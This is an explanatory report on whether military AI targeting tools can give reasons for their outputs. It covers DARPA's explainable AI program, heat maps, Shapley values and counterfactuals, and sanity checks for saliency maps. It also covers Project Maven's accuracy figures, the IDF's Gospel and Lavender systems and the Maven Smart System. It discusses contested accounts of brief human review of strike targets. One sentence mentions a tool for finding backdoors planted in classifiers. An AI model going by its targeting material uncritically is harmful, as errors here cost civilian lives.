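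According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey also said before the group adopted its report that it would join the consensus only on the understanding that the text created no new obligations and did not require states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. Withholding this material would seriously limit outside investigators, because nobody can replay a weapon's decision without access to its software.

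The group adopted the non-binding report by consensus, officially on 4 September but actually in the early hours of the 5th. By then, according to Human Rights Watch, 76 states supported negotiating a treaty, including 70 parties to the convention.

Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the convention's review conference in November 2026 gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one, which 163 states had called for in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. It again urged states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons.

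## DARPA's explainable AI program and the explanation of one image classification

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-term research for the US military, announced a program on explainable AI (XAI) in 2016, four years before the Defense Department adopted its "traceable" principle. DARPA's goal was more ambitious than the principle, because it wanted AI systems to give a reason for each output to the analyst or soldier who had to act on it. The program ended in 2021, but researchers and manufacturers still use the kinds of explanation it worked on. Later experiments have shown a good deal about when to believe these explanations.

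### What DARPA wanted for analysts and operators

Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, listed six questions that a user has for an AI system. Two of them, "Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?", concern a single output. The user also wants to know when the system succeeds, when it fails and when to trust it, and a good model card can help answer those questions. The sixth question is how to correct an error. In nomination 137, the invented example of a building in a town, the error might be relying too much on the four-year-old database entry.

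*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes two intended users. The first is an intelligence analyst who receives recommendations from software that searches huge collections of video and images. Many of the recommendations are false alarms, and the analyst has to decide which to report. The second is an operator who sends autonomous vehicles on missions and has to decide which tasks to trust them with next time. In the illustration of the analyst's problem, the software labels a scene as two trucks performing a loading activity and must show why it chose that label. This example is very similar to the lorries outside building 137.

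Work began in May 2017 with 11 teams of developers. Some modified neural networks so that they learned features people can name or produced explanations along with their answers. Others built models that people can read directly. A few left the network unchanged, varied its inputs and fitted a simpler model to its outputs. A separate team studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator.

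One of Gunning's slides shows how persuasive such explanations could look. The caption under a photograph names the species of woodpecker and cites the bird's black and white colouring and the red spot on its head as reasons. But Gunning and Aha explain that developers could train a second network to write explanations without identifying the features that the first network had used. The caption could then describe the bird correctly even though the first network might have recognised it by the branch it was sitting on.

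DARPA therefore planned to judge explanations by their effect on people. Participants would do a task with a system that explained itself, the same system with partial or no explanations, and a conventional system that could not explain itself. Experimenters would measure whether participants were satisfied, could predict what the system would do, trusted it to the right degree and did the task better. Much of the test material was civilian. Teams proposed to use the game StarCraft, cooking videos and pictures from social media, though some worked with a drone simulator.

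*Explainable AI (XAI)*, Turek's slides from the end of the program, described some useful tools for developers. One, Guided Zoom, compares the evidence behind a network's first answer with the evidence the network relied on in training, and can correct the answer. It raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on a set of bird photographs, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on types of aircraft. Another tool helped people find "backdoors", hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training to make a classifier fail on command. As of September 2020, a person with this tool did better than the automated detectors alone.

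A year after its scheduled end, the program had not achieved its larger aim. The U.S. Department of Defense's *XAI* (2022) said that autonomous systems were still less effective because they could not explain their decisions to users. One of the program's teams, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), concluded that explanations have to be highly tailored to their scenario. An army therefore could not buy one explanation tool and use it for every system.

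### Heat maps and covered patches

Researchers call an explanation "local" if it concerns one result and "global" if it concerns the whole model, according to a review of 100 articles, *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025). An officer looking at a single image needs a local explanation.

Suppose that a drone photographs a vehicle and a neural network gives it a score of 0.90 for "tank", above the 0.80 needed for an alert. The network receives the photograph as a grid of pixels, each with numbers for its colours. The oldest way to explain the score is a gradient heat map, which shows how much the score would change if each pixel became very slightly brighter. The software runs the picture through the network, then works backwards from the score, layer by layer, using the chain rule of calculus to calculate a slope for every pixel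 in a single pass. It colours the pixels with the steepest slopes red, whether those slopes are positive or negative. Red pixels on the vehicle's gun barrel mean that the network was sensitive to the barrel. If the red pixels are on the road, the officer has reason to be suspicious of the score.

This method understates the evidence when the network is almost certain. The last step in many classifiers converts the evidence into a score between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve, whose slope at a score *s* is *s* × (1 − *s*). At 0.90 the slope is 0.09, but at 0.99 it is only about 0.01, so a barrel contributing the same evidence would look about nine times fainter on the map at the higher score. Researchers have devised several variants to address this, but these can produce quite different maps of the same picture.

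Covering parts of the image, a method called occlusion, is easier to understand. The software covers one patch with a grey square, runs the network again and records how far the score falls. It repeats this across the whole picture. Suppose the score falls from 0.90 to 0.20 when the square hides the barrel, and from 0.90 to 0.30 when it hides the tracks. Both parts clearly matter, but the two drops, 0.70 and 0.60, add up to 1.30, which is more than the entire score. This happens because the network needs the barrel and the tracks together, and occlusion attributes the full loss to each. If the training images contained no grey squares, the square itself may also lower the score, so part of the drop would not come from hiding the tank.

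HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB's *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) illustrates how heat maps could be used on a submarine's periscope display. In its example, the software can't determine whether a boat is military or civilian. A heat map for each label shows that a harpoon raised the military score. The boat is a fishing boat, so the operator can discount the harpoon. This explanation meets most of the requirements for a legible reason because the operator can check it against the picture and dispute it. However, the example is a drawing of a hypothetical screen, not a trial with a crew, and HENSOLDT has an interest in the result because it makes military sensors.

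### Shapley values and the smallest change

Shapley values divide the credit for a score into shares that always add up to the total. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed them in game theory in 1953 as a way to share a coalition's gains among its members. Here the members are parts of the picture. The software reveals the parts in every possible order, records how much each part adds to the score when it is revealed, and averages each part's contributions across all the orders.

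The score is 0.10 when the barrel (A) and the tracks (B) are both hidden, 0.30 when only the barrel is visible, 0.20 when only the tracks are visible and 0.90 when both are visible.

| Order | Barrel (A) adds | Tracks (B) add |
|---|---|---|
| Barrel first | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 |
| Tracks first | 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The two averages add up to 0.80, exactly the difference between the full picture and the picture with both parts hidden. The work grows quickly with more parts. Twenty parts have 2²⁰ combinations, just over a million, so in practice software tries a sample of them and estimates the rest.

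The result depends on how a part of the image is hidden, because a network cannot run on half a picture and the software has to put something where the missing part was. Suppose the figures above came from filling the gap with plain grey, and an engineer now fills it with patches from a reference collection of photographs, many of which show other armoured vehicles. A barrel above another vehicle's hull still looks a lot like a tank, so the score for the barrel alone is now 0.70. For simplicity, the other three scores stay the same. The barrel adds 0.60 when it comes first and 0.70 when it comes second, an average of 0.65. The tracks add 0.20 when they come second and 0.10 when they come first, an average of 0.15.

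Both explanations are for the same network, photograph and score of 0.90, but the barrel counts for slightly more than the tracks in one and more than four times as much in the other. They differ because they compare the photograph with different alternatives, not because either contains a mistake. An officer who sees only the final percentages cannot tell which alternatives were used. A decision record that stores a Shapley explanation should also store the reference data, because nobody can reproduce the explanation without it.

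A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would alter the output, without dividing credit among factors. The software looks for the picture *x′* closest to the original *x* among those that score below 0.80. In the example with grey patches, hiding either the barrel or the tracks is enough. If closeness is measured by the area covered, and the barrel takes up less of the picture than the tracks, the explanation is "without the barrel, no alert". Most people find this kind of statement natural, and it shows whether changing a factor would have changed the decision.

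It is difficult to decide what counts as a small change. Networks are known to switch their answer after tiny changes to many pixels that people would not notice. Such a change may well be the smallest mathematically, but it would be useless to an officer. Developers therefore restrict the search to changes that could really occur, such as a missing barrel or a different season. This restriction is their choice, not a property of the network. Several equally small changes may also each switch the answer. An officer who learns only about the barrel might not realise that the tracks were just as necessary to the classification.

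### Testing whether the explanations are faithful

A heat map can look right without reflecting what the network has learned. A person who knows what a tank looks like could highlight the tank in an image without using a network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) presents a simple test of whether a map depends on what the network has learned. If it does, destroying that learning should change the map.

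Researchers took a network that could classify everyday photographs and replaced its parameters with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting nearest the output and working back towards the input. After each step they made new heat maps and measured how similar these were to the originals. In another test they trained networks on images with shuffled labels. Those networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images, because the shuffled labels had no relation to what the images showed.

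Plain gradient maps passed, as did Grad-CAM, a method that uses slopes from one of the network's later layers to produce a coarse map of important regions. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network and produces unusually crisp maps, failed. Its maps hardly changed when the researchers filled the upper layers, where the network makes its final distinctions between classes, with random numbers. The researchers pointed out that some maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a trained model. A crisp outline of the vehicle could therefore reassure an officer about a network that had not learned to recognize tanks.

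Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* that a map made of uninformative noise can score very well on the test, because noise changes completely every time. They also found that the strongest signals from the untouched lower layers tend to stay strong as they pass through the randomised layers, so even a faithful map should change only to a limited extent. On their evidence, the test should not be used to rank methods. Still, a method that gives nearly the same map whether or not the network can recognise anything is poor evidence of how the network recognised a tank.

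Methods that pass can still contradict one another. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they ran into conflicting explanations in their daily work. The researchers then compared six popular methods on four datasets of tables, text and images, and found that the methods often disagreed about which features mattered most. Many practitioners chose between them by rules of thumb, such as preferring a method they knew. Such rules may be adequate for a shop's sales forecast, but in an inquiry into an air strike, they could let an army and a victim's lawyer each choose whichever reputable method suited their case.

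*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) examines methods whose contributions add up to the score, as they do in the table above. It proves that, for models as flexible as neural networks, such methods can fail to beat random guessing when used to predict how the model would behave if the input changed. The proof does not show that they always fail this badly, but an impressive-looking attribution does not guarantee that a user can predict the model's behavior. The paper recommends deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model again to find out.

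This advice suits investigators well. There are many possible answers to why the system nominated building 137, but investigators can find out whether it would have done so without the database entry by running it once more on the stored input with that entry removed.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

A faithful explanation is of little use if the officer still accepts a wrong output. Some of the most encouraging evidence comes from *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), which simulated a military task. Participants directed several unmanned vehicles with software that recommended plans and was sometimes wrong. They performed better when the screen also showed the software's reasoning, and better still when it showed predicted outcomes and uncertainties. Neither their response time nor their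 workload increased. People can check reasoning about routes, speeds and sensors, as in this experiment, but an explanation of an image classifier gives them less information to check.

DARPA's teams tested explanations on about 12,700 people. About 10,800 took part unsupervised, for instance through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and a researcher guided the other 1,900. Turek does not say how many were soldiers and how many were civilians. People preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and were most useful when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual. The mental effort of interpreting an explanation could also make performance worse. Turek's summary gives no effect sizes, so readers can't tell from it how many more errors people caught.

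One of these studies concerned collapsed lungs, a common battlefield injury. Software explained its reading of an X-ray by displaying similar examples from its training data. Radiologists who saw these examples could predict the software's answer better than they could predict the patient's condition. The examples taught them about the software, as an explanation is supposed to, but not necessarily about whether the patient had a collapsed lung. A targeting officer could likewise learn to predict the system's nominations very well without getting any better at recognising a weapons depot.

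More recent experiments with civilians give reasons for caution. In a study described in AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023), people stood in for the organisers of a scientific conference and matched papers with suitable reviewers. Most of those who saw passages highlighted by popular XAI methods thought the highlights helped, but their decisions were statistically worse. If the designers had asked only for participants' opinions, they would have judged the explanations a success.

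Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, identified one way this happens. Explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. People seem to have treated the explanation as an argument for the answer rather than using it to check the answer. In the experiment on military decision-making carried by Schneier on Security, participants evaluated more thoughtfully with explainable features. The two results are compatible, since people can think harder and still be persuaded.

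*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to reconcile the findings. In five studies, 731 participants solved mazes with the help of an AI that was sometimes wrong. An explanation reduced blind acceptance when it made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze alone. When the explanation saved little effort, people ignored it. This fits DARPA's finding about difficult tasks, and it suggests looking for a targeting system whose explanations are easy to check. An officer can check "The database entry contributed most and is four years old" by looking at one date, whereas a heat map with a red smear over a roof gives the officer nothing to look up.

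Time pressure can make even a good explanation useless. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, quotes an officer who described agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Zhang and colleagues cite earlier reviews in which most explanations were still static, so users could look at them but not ask a further question.

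### What Maven's accuracy figures tell an operator

Project Maven shows what people can learn about a system without any explanation of its individual outputs. The Pentagon started it in April 2017 to find objects in drone footage, and it later grew into a targeting platform. According to the best-known figures, soldiers correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven's rate is closer to 60%, and only 30% in snow. *NYT* (York, 2024), a Kyiv Independent article, attributes these figures to Bloomberg, where Manson published them at the end of February 2024. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson recalled seeing Maven demonstrated at the Army's 18th Airborne Corps in about 2023.

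The figures date from when Maven was more than six years old, so they don't measure how its first algorithms performed, although they are often read that way. They are also too old to describe Maven in late 2026.

An operator can conclude from these three numbers that Maven should not be relied on in snow, and that it can be useful even though soldiers are better at the task. If soldiers miss 16% of tanks and Maven misses 40%, and their errors are independent, both miss the same tank only 6.4% of the time. Their errors are probably not independent, because a blurred picture is hard for both, so the real figure is probably higher. If the 60% is an average that includes snow, Maven does better than 60% in other weather. For example, if a quarter of the test pictures contained snow, the figure for the rest would be 70%.

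However, the press reports do not define "correctly identify". It could mean that Maven finds 60% of the tanks in view, or that 60% of the things it labels as tanks are tanks. An officer worried about an ambush needs to know how many tanks Maven misses, while an officer approving a strike needs to know how many of its labels are wrong, because a strike on a tractor mislabelled as a tank could kill a farmer.

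Reports about Maven's first months show why such definitions matter. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report by the news site Defense One that the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week after combat trials began. Kraus, following Manson, reports that Maven's detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time. The reports may concern different places and versions of the software, but both could be true of the same algorithm on the same day. Suppose the footage shows 100 vehicles, and the algorithm finds 80 of them but also marks 100 rocks, huts and shadows as vehicles. It has then found 80% of the vehicles, but 100 of its 180 detections, or 56%, are wrong.

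Good evaluation documents would settle this by defining the measure and breaking the results down by terrain and weather. Maven's developers knew early on that conditions affected performance. According to IBTimes UK, a Pentagon general told reporters that a new location might have more scrub, fewer buildings, or animals absent from the training videos, so the first five days of a deployment were important for refining the algorithm. Manson told Hendrix that in Somalia the algorithm analyzed each frame of video separately, so its labels flickered on and off and analysts stopped using it. Manson also described later work on drone boats, in which spray on the lens could make an algorithm lose track of a ship. In May 2026, GZERO Media (2026) listed algorithms that fail outside the environment they were trained in among the technology's limits.

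All this would help a commander decide when to use Maven. But an analyst who has to decide whether a white shape is a snow-covered tank or a barn roof needs help with that particular image, such as a heat map highlighting the gun barrel, data from a second sensor, or more time to look.

### Readable models and their price in accuracy

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, rejects this approach for decisions with serious consequences. She argues that a post-hoc explanation must sometimes be wrong about the model it explains, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. She wants developers to start with models that people can read. Her best-known example is a list of a few if-then rules that predicts rearrest from a person's age, sex and criminal record about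 as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use.

DARPA built its program around the usual objection to readable models, which is that they are less accurate. The program's founding graph placed deep learning at the accurate, opaque end and decision trees at the other. Gunning and Aha labelled the graph "notional", meaning that it was not plotted from measurements, though they also wrote of an "inherent tension" between accuracy and readability. This was a reasonable guess about the technology of 2016, but many people came to treat it as a finding.

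Rudin's examples are convincing for data that fits in a table, where each column already means something, such as a person's age. A single pixel means nothing by itself, and a short list of rules about pixels would recognise very little. Rudin's group therefore built a network that compares parts of a picture with stored examples and adds up the similarities. It classifies a bird, for example, because its head looks like the head of a known species. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) reported that the network was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same type, and that combining several such networks closed the gap. Guided Zoom, which used explanations to correct a classifier, raised accuracy slightly but did not make the network itself readable.

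So the trade-off is real for images but smaller than DARPA's graph suggests, at least for photographs of birds. Grainy infrared video from a moving drone may be different. A loss of three points might also be acceptable or far too large, depending on whether the system sorts footage for later viewing or nominates buildings for attack.

Readability is also less clear-cut than Rudin's argument requires. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does It?*, showed that image compression people barely notice can change the comparisons in such networks, so two patches that the network scores as similar may look quite different to a person. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, asked people to anticipate the outputs of different models in two areas of public policy. They found that supposedly readable models were not reliably easier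 to understand than black boxes. A person can read each branch of a decision tree with 400 branches and still not understand the tree as a whole.

Hybrid designs are meant to make the most important part of a system readable. In *Model of a Military Autonomous Device Following International Humanitarian Law*, Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023) propose a weapon whose decisions pass through explicit legal tests. Some components estimate the facts, such as the nature of the target and the harm to expect from an attack. Separate, human-readable rules then determine whether the attack would be permissible given those facts. Zurek, Kwik and van Engers do not claim to have built the device.

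For nomination 137, a hybrid system would still use a neural network to count lorries in the drone footage. A written rule would then combine the count with the other information, and might block any nomination that relied on a database entry more than a year old. The officer could read the rule, see that it had blocked the nomination, and object if a patrol had confirmed the entry that morning. An investigator could follow the same steps years later without computing Shapley values, provided someone had stored the lorry count and the entry's date.

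The count would remain opaque. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB likewise say of their own systems, which also combine networks with rules, that each layer needs to be transparent and so does the combination, which they call "highly challenging". If the network mistakes hay wagons for lorries, the rule will still work as designed and give a clear reason for a bad nomination. The Patriot battery in Kuwait also had rules that engineers could read, and those rules classified a Tornado as a missile.

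## What analysts knew about each Lavender and Gospel recommendation

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used two intelligence tools in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings and other structures as targets to an intelligence analyst. Lavender reportedly scored people by how likely they were to be militants. Israeli intelligence staff and the IDF give conflicting accounts of whether analysts examined the reasons for a recommendation before they approved it.

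The staff's account comes mainly from Yuval Abraham, a journalist at +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call. His November 2023 report on the Gospel drew on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community, and his April 2024 report on Lavender drew on six intelligence officers, all unnamed. The IDF replied on the record, but it described its procedures, not how analysts handled any particular target. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot fully check the claims without access to the systems.

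### The Gospel's target files

The IDF has confirmed that it uses the Gospel. In a press release of 2 November 2023, quoted in Defense Mirror's *The Truth About Israel’s “Gospel”*, the IDF said that the system extracts current intelligence automatically and produces a recommendation. The goal was a "complete match" between this recommendation and a person's own identification of the target.

Aviv Kochavi, a former IDF chief of staff, told the news site Ynet that "the machine produced 100 targets in one day" during an operation in 2021, whereas the army had once produced 50 a year for Gaza. The IDF's spokesperson said the army attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the 2023 war, about 430 a day. Neither said how many of those 15,000 the Gospel had recommended.

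How analysts used a recommendation is less certain. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* quotes a member of the unit that prepares targets, who said that staff worked from a checklist, had no time to look deeply into a target and felt judged by how many they produced. A former intelligence officer said that a person would look over each target before an attack but need not spend long on it. Neither said how many minutes a review took.

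Five sources said that the file on a private home included the number of civilians an attack might kill. Sources who had prepared high-rise targets in earlier wars said that the file usually contained an alleged link to Hamas, such as an office on one floor. An analyst can check and dispute such a claim, but the sources did not say whether the file showed where it came from or how old it was. The files used in 2023 may also have been different.

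The Association for Civil Rights in Israel (ACRI) obtained the most specific official answer through a freedom-of-information request. According to ACRI's *Examining the use of "The Gospel" System*, the IDF replied in February 2024 that the Gospel gives the analyst the information behind a recommendation in a form that is easy to collect and understand. The IDF said the analyst then examines the intelligence independently and recommends whether to approve the target, and at least one other party separately reviews that decision.

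If the Gospel had nominated building 137, this procedure would have shown the analyst the four-year-old database entry. It might not have shown that the entry had raised the score from 0.61 to 0.83, because a list of sources does not show which of them decided the result. This omission matters less if the analyst reads all the sources and reaches an independent view of the building. The IDF and the anonymous sources could both be right about the software, because it may display all the underlying intelligence while an analyst under pressure to produce targets opens very little of it.

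### Twenty seconds for each name

Lavender scored people from 1 to 100 by how closely they matched the characteristics of known militants, according to Fortune's (2024) summary of Abraham's findings. Fortune warned that it could not verify his unnamed sources. According to Dawn, those sources said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war. Another system, Where's Daddy?, reportedly alerted the military when these people returned home, often to their families.

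*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), in a passage reprinted by Longreads (2024), reports that the army gave officers general permission to act on Lavender's lists. It did not require them to look closely at "why the machine made those choices" or read the intelligence behind them. One source said they personally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, just to make sure the target was male.

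If this is accurate, the raw intelligence existed but nobody was required to read it, as the sources complained. That is a different obstacle from the one neural networks pose. At 20 seconds each, one analyst could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At half an hour each, the reviews would take 18,500 hours, or roughly 23 working days for 100 analysts. Those analysts would have had other work, but the army could have made time for longer reviews by assigning more people or approving fewer targets.

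The IDF disputes most of this. The table compares the sources' claims with what the IDF told the Guardian in April 2024 and what it published that June (IDF, 2024).

| Question | Anonymous sources | IDF on the record |
|---|---|---|
| What is Lavender? | An AI system that scores people | A database that cross-references existing intelligence; the IDF uses no AI system that predicts whether a person is a terrorist |
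| What does a listing mean? | In the first weeks, officers could adopt it as a target | It does not confirm that the person is a lawful target, and analysts cannot rely on it alone |
| How long did a review take? | About 20 seconds, according to one officer | No figure |
| Who checked the target? | People who often served as a "rubber stamp" | A trained analyst, then an authorised intelligence officer, then the commander who decides on the strike |
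| Did anyone have to examine why the system made its choice? | No | For the Gospel, the analyst must examine the basis of each suggestion; for Lavender, the analyst must verify the target independently |
| How often was the system wrong? | About 10% of the time | No figure; the IDF says it updates the database regularly and verifies its data |
| How did the army weigh civilian deaths? | At times by category, such as every target expected to kill five civilians or fewer | Separately for each strike, never by category |

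The IDF has confirmed that Lavender exists, that it holds information on suspected militants and that analysts use it. The scores, the 37,000 names, the 20-second review time and the error rate come from anonymous sources. The accounts of six officers with direct experience are substantial evidence, but the 20-second figure describes one officer's habit and may not be typical.

Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts "at least partially consonant", since in both, software does the initial screening before a person gets involved, and asks what vetting came next. The IDF describes its rules, whereas the officers describe practice during a few intense weeks, and staff can ignore even strict rules. Records of the approvals would be better evidence than either account. If analysts followed the procedure, each target's file should contain an analyst's findings and a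 second officer's approval, ideally with the times at which each person opened and closed the file. An outside investigator could read a few hundred of these records to learn whether 20-second reviews were normal.

Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) concluded that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. According to its news release *Gaza* (2024), the organisation had sent the military detailed questions in May 2024 and received no answer.

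### What a 10% error rate leaves open

Abraham reports that the army authorised wide use of Lavender after staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred of its targets and found about 90% correct. The invented system that nominated building 137 has the same precision, and the figure has the same limits here. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list did not belong there, but analysts could not tell from the figure which ones.

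Checking that a target was male would have helped very little, because a civilian man wrongly listed as a militant would always pass. If one in ten of the wrongly listed people were women, the check would remove 370 names and leave 3,330 wrong ones among the remaining 36,630, so the error rate would fall from 10% to 9.1%.

The 90% also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. According to Fortune's summary, the data used to train Lavender included civil defence workers, who do rescue work. A system trained on such examples may mark other rescue workers as militants. If the checkers used the same loose definition of a militant, they would have counted those cases as correct, and the true error rate would be higher than 10%.

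According to Abraham's sources, Lavender's good average performance became a reason to stop examining individual cases. The AI Incident Database's copy of the report says officers treated Lavender's outputs "as if it were a human decision". A human analyst would normally have to give reasons for proposing a target.

### Why nobody can dispute a bare score

If the army set a threshold of 80 and Lavender gave a man in Gaza City a score of 83 (both numbers are invented), an analyst who saw only the score could check only that it was above the threshold. The score may rest on an intercepted order to fire a rocket or on frequent calls to a cousin, and another man could score 83 for different reasons.

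A reason the analyst could understand would give them something to investigate. For example, they might learn that a phone registered to the man had called three known militants, that his score would have been 58 without those calls, and that intelligence staff had last confirmed before the war who carried the phone. Phones change hands in a territory where most people have fled their homes. If the man's brother-in-law now has the phone, the case against the man fails.

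Knowing how the score relates to probability would not help much. Developers can calibrate a system so that 83% of the people who score 83 are militants, but that figure also describes a group, like the 78% for buildings in towns.

A person also sets the threshold score at which someone becomes a suspect. If a commander lowers it from 80 to 75, a man with a score of 77 becomes a suspect although nothing about him has changed. A record of his case would therefore have to include the threshold, who set it and when. He could not contest any of this because he would not know he had a score.

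The IDF describes Lavender as a database that makes no predictions. If that is accurate, an analyst would see separate pieces of intelligence about a person and could trace each to its source. Clear reasons would be easier to give than for a neural network's output, so the IDF would have less excuse in any case where it could not give them.

### The Israeli case for a functional understanding

The law of armed conflict requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify targets. Mimran argues in *Artificial Intelligence in the Israel-Hamas War* (JUSTICE 76, 2026) that they therefore need a "functional understanding" of the software, including which data it uses, how it weights them and where the data are vulnerable. He wants armies to train commanders in simulations until they can recognize anomalies, give them access to technical experts, and set procedures that encourage them to use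 the system critically. Mimran, an Israeli legal scholar who served in the reserves as an adviser to the head of the IDF's southern command, writes that the IDF does this.

The argument makes practical sense. A commander trained in this way would know that the system behind nomination 137 relies heavily on a database of depots whose entries go out of date, and so would ask how old this entry is. That question is more useful than a heat map. But the training still teaches only about the system in general, as a model card does, and it helps only if the commander can look up the entry and has time to do so.

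Teaching commanders how much each input counts is harder. In a system that adds up points, a database entry might always add 20 points to a building's score, so a commander who knows the rule knows how much the entry contributed in each case. In a neural network, the entry's contribution varies from case to case, so the commander could learn that such entries usually matter a great deal, but not how much one mattered for a particular building.

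Mimran also relies on later human checks. He explains that the IDF uses these tools only to gather intelligence, at an early stage of developing a target, and that others then corroborate the findings. Legal advisers verify both the facts and the lawfulness of an attack. Mimran writes that a commander should start from the sensor data, the times of the images and the intercepted communications, and add professional judgement. If all this happens, the commander can justify an attack with evidence that doesn't depend on the software, such as the patrol's sighting of weapons going into building 137.

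But Mimran's account of the procedure closely follows the IDF's own publications, including the June 2024 statement, the reply to the Guardian and the answer to ACRI, all of which he cites. It therefore doesn't independently confirm that the IDF follows the procedure. The anonymous officers complained that this later scrutiny had shrunk to almost nothing.

He concedes that an AI system's inability to explain its decisions comprehensibly "might hinder investigations of military incidents", and adds that states must be able to stand behind and "explain every decision". A functional understanding alone cannot meet that demand. An investigator cannot learn from the commander's training why a dead man's name was on a list, and will need the intelligence on the man and a record of who examined it.

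Mimran proposes a legal review before an army adopts a system. He considers the Gospel and Fire Factory, a system for planning air strikes, to be means of warfare that call for such a review. He also wants military AI to provide explanations that people can understand. A 1977 treaty requires its parties to review new weapons. Neither Israel nor the United States is a party, though the United States reviews new weapons anyway and, by his account, Israel does not.

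### Later reporting and the demand for an inquiry

In December 2024, a Washington Post investigation reported that senior IDF officers had debated whether AI systems' recommendations received enough scrutiny, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary. In the NZ Herald's republished version, an intelligence official said that an officer had to sign off on every recommendation, and the IDF said its tools had "minimised collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process". That claim is difficult to test without figures for the same process with and without the tools.

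In March 2025, Abraham reported in a joint investigation with the Guardian that the army's cyber-intelligence unit, Unit 8200, was developing a different technology, a large language model trained on millions of intercepted Arabic conversations (Abraham, 2025, translated into Arabic by the site Noon Post). Such a model could give an analyst a fluent paragraph about a suspect instead of a number, and the analyst would then have to check whether the intercepted conversations supported it.

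Little new evidence has emerged about the two older systems, the Gospel and Lavender. IEMed (2025), a yearbook article on what outsiders can understand of the IDF's AI, traces public knowledge of them to the press investigations of 2023 and 2024. The IDF's statement, updated on 19 October 2026, now answers common questions and repeats that a human analyst must assess the intelligence before anyone proposes a target, but it contains no review times, error rates or examples of an analyst's findings.

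Legal requests have not produced them either. The Jerusalem Post described ACRI's information request as typical preparation for a petition to Israel's High Court. The military's legal branch replied to ACRI on 29 February 2024 that the use of the Gospel was "fully consistent" with Israeli and international law. ACRI was not satisfied, and on 17 April it and the Akevot Institute asked the attorney general to set up an independent team from outside the army to examine the system. ACRI's published account ends with that request.

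## Tracing one answer of a language model in the Maven Smart System

The language model that Unit 8200 was reportedly developing would give an analyst text to check instead of a score. American analysts already use such models in the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. The US government owns the platform, and the data company Palantir develops it (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). A Pentagon official said that more than 100,000 personnel were using it by September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). If a user acts on a wrong answer, an investigator has to find out what the model was given, what it produced, and why.

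### From a yellow box to a strike

The fullest public description of Maven is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by CSIS, a research institute in Washington. Maven puts drone video, satellite images, radar, signals intelligence and documents on one map. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has grown significantly since. Staff used to collect this information by hand from separate terminals. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and Project Maven's founding director, recalled that they spent 97% of their time gathering the data and 3% analysing it.

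Computer-vision models search the imagery for objects, and Maven draws a yellow box around each one they find. A person can check the label. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user then selects a detected object as a target, which turns the detection into a target nomination. The software proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit the target, taking account of time, distance and fuel. The user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

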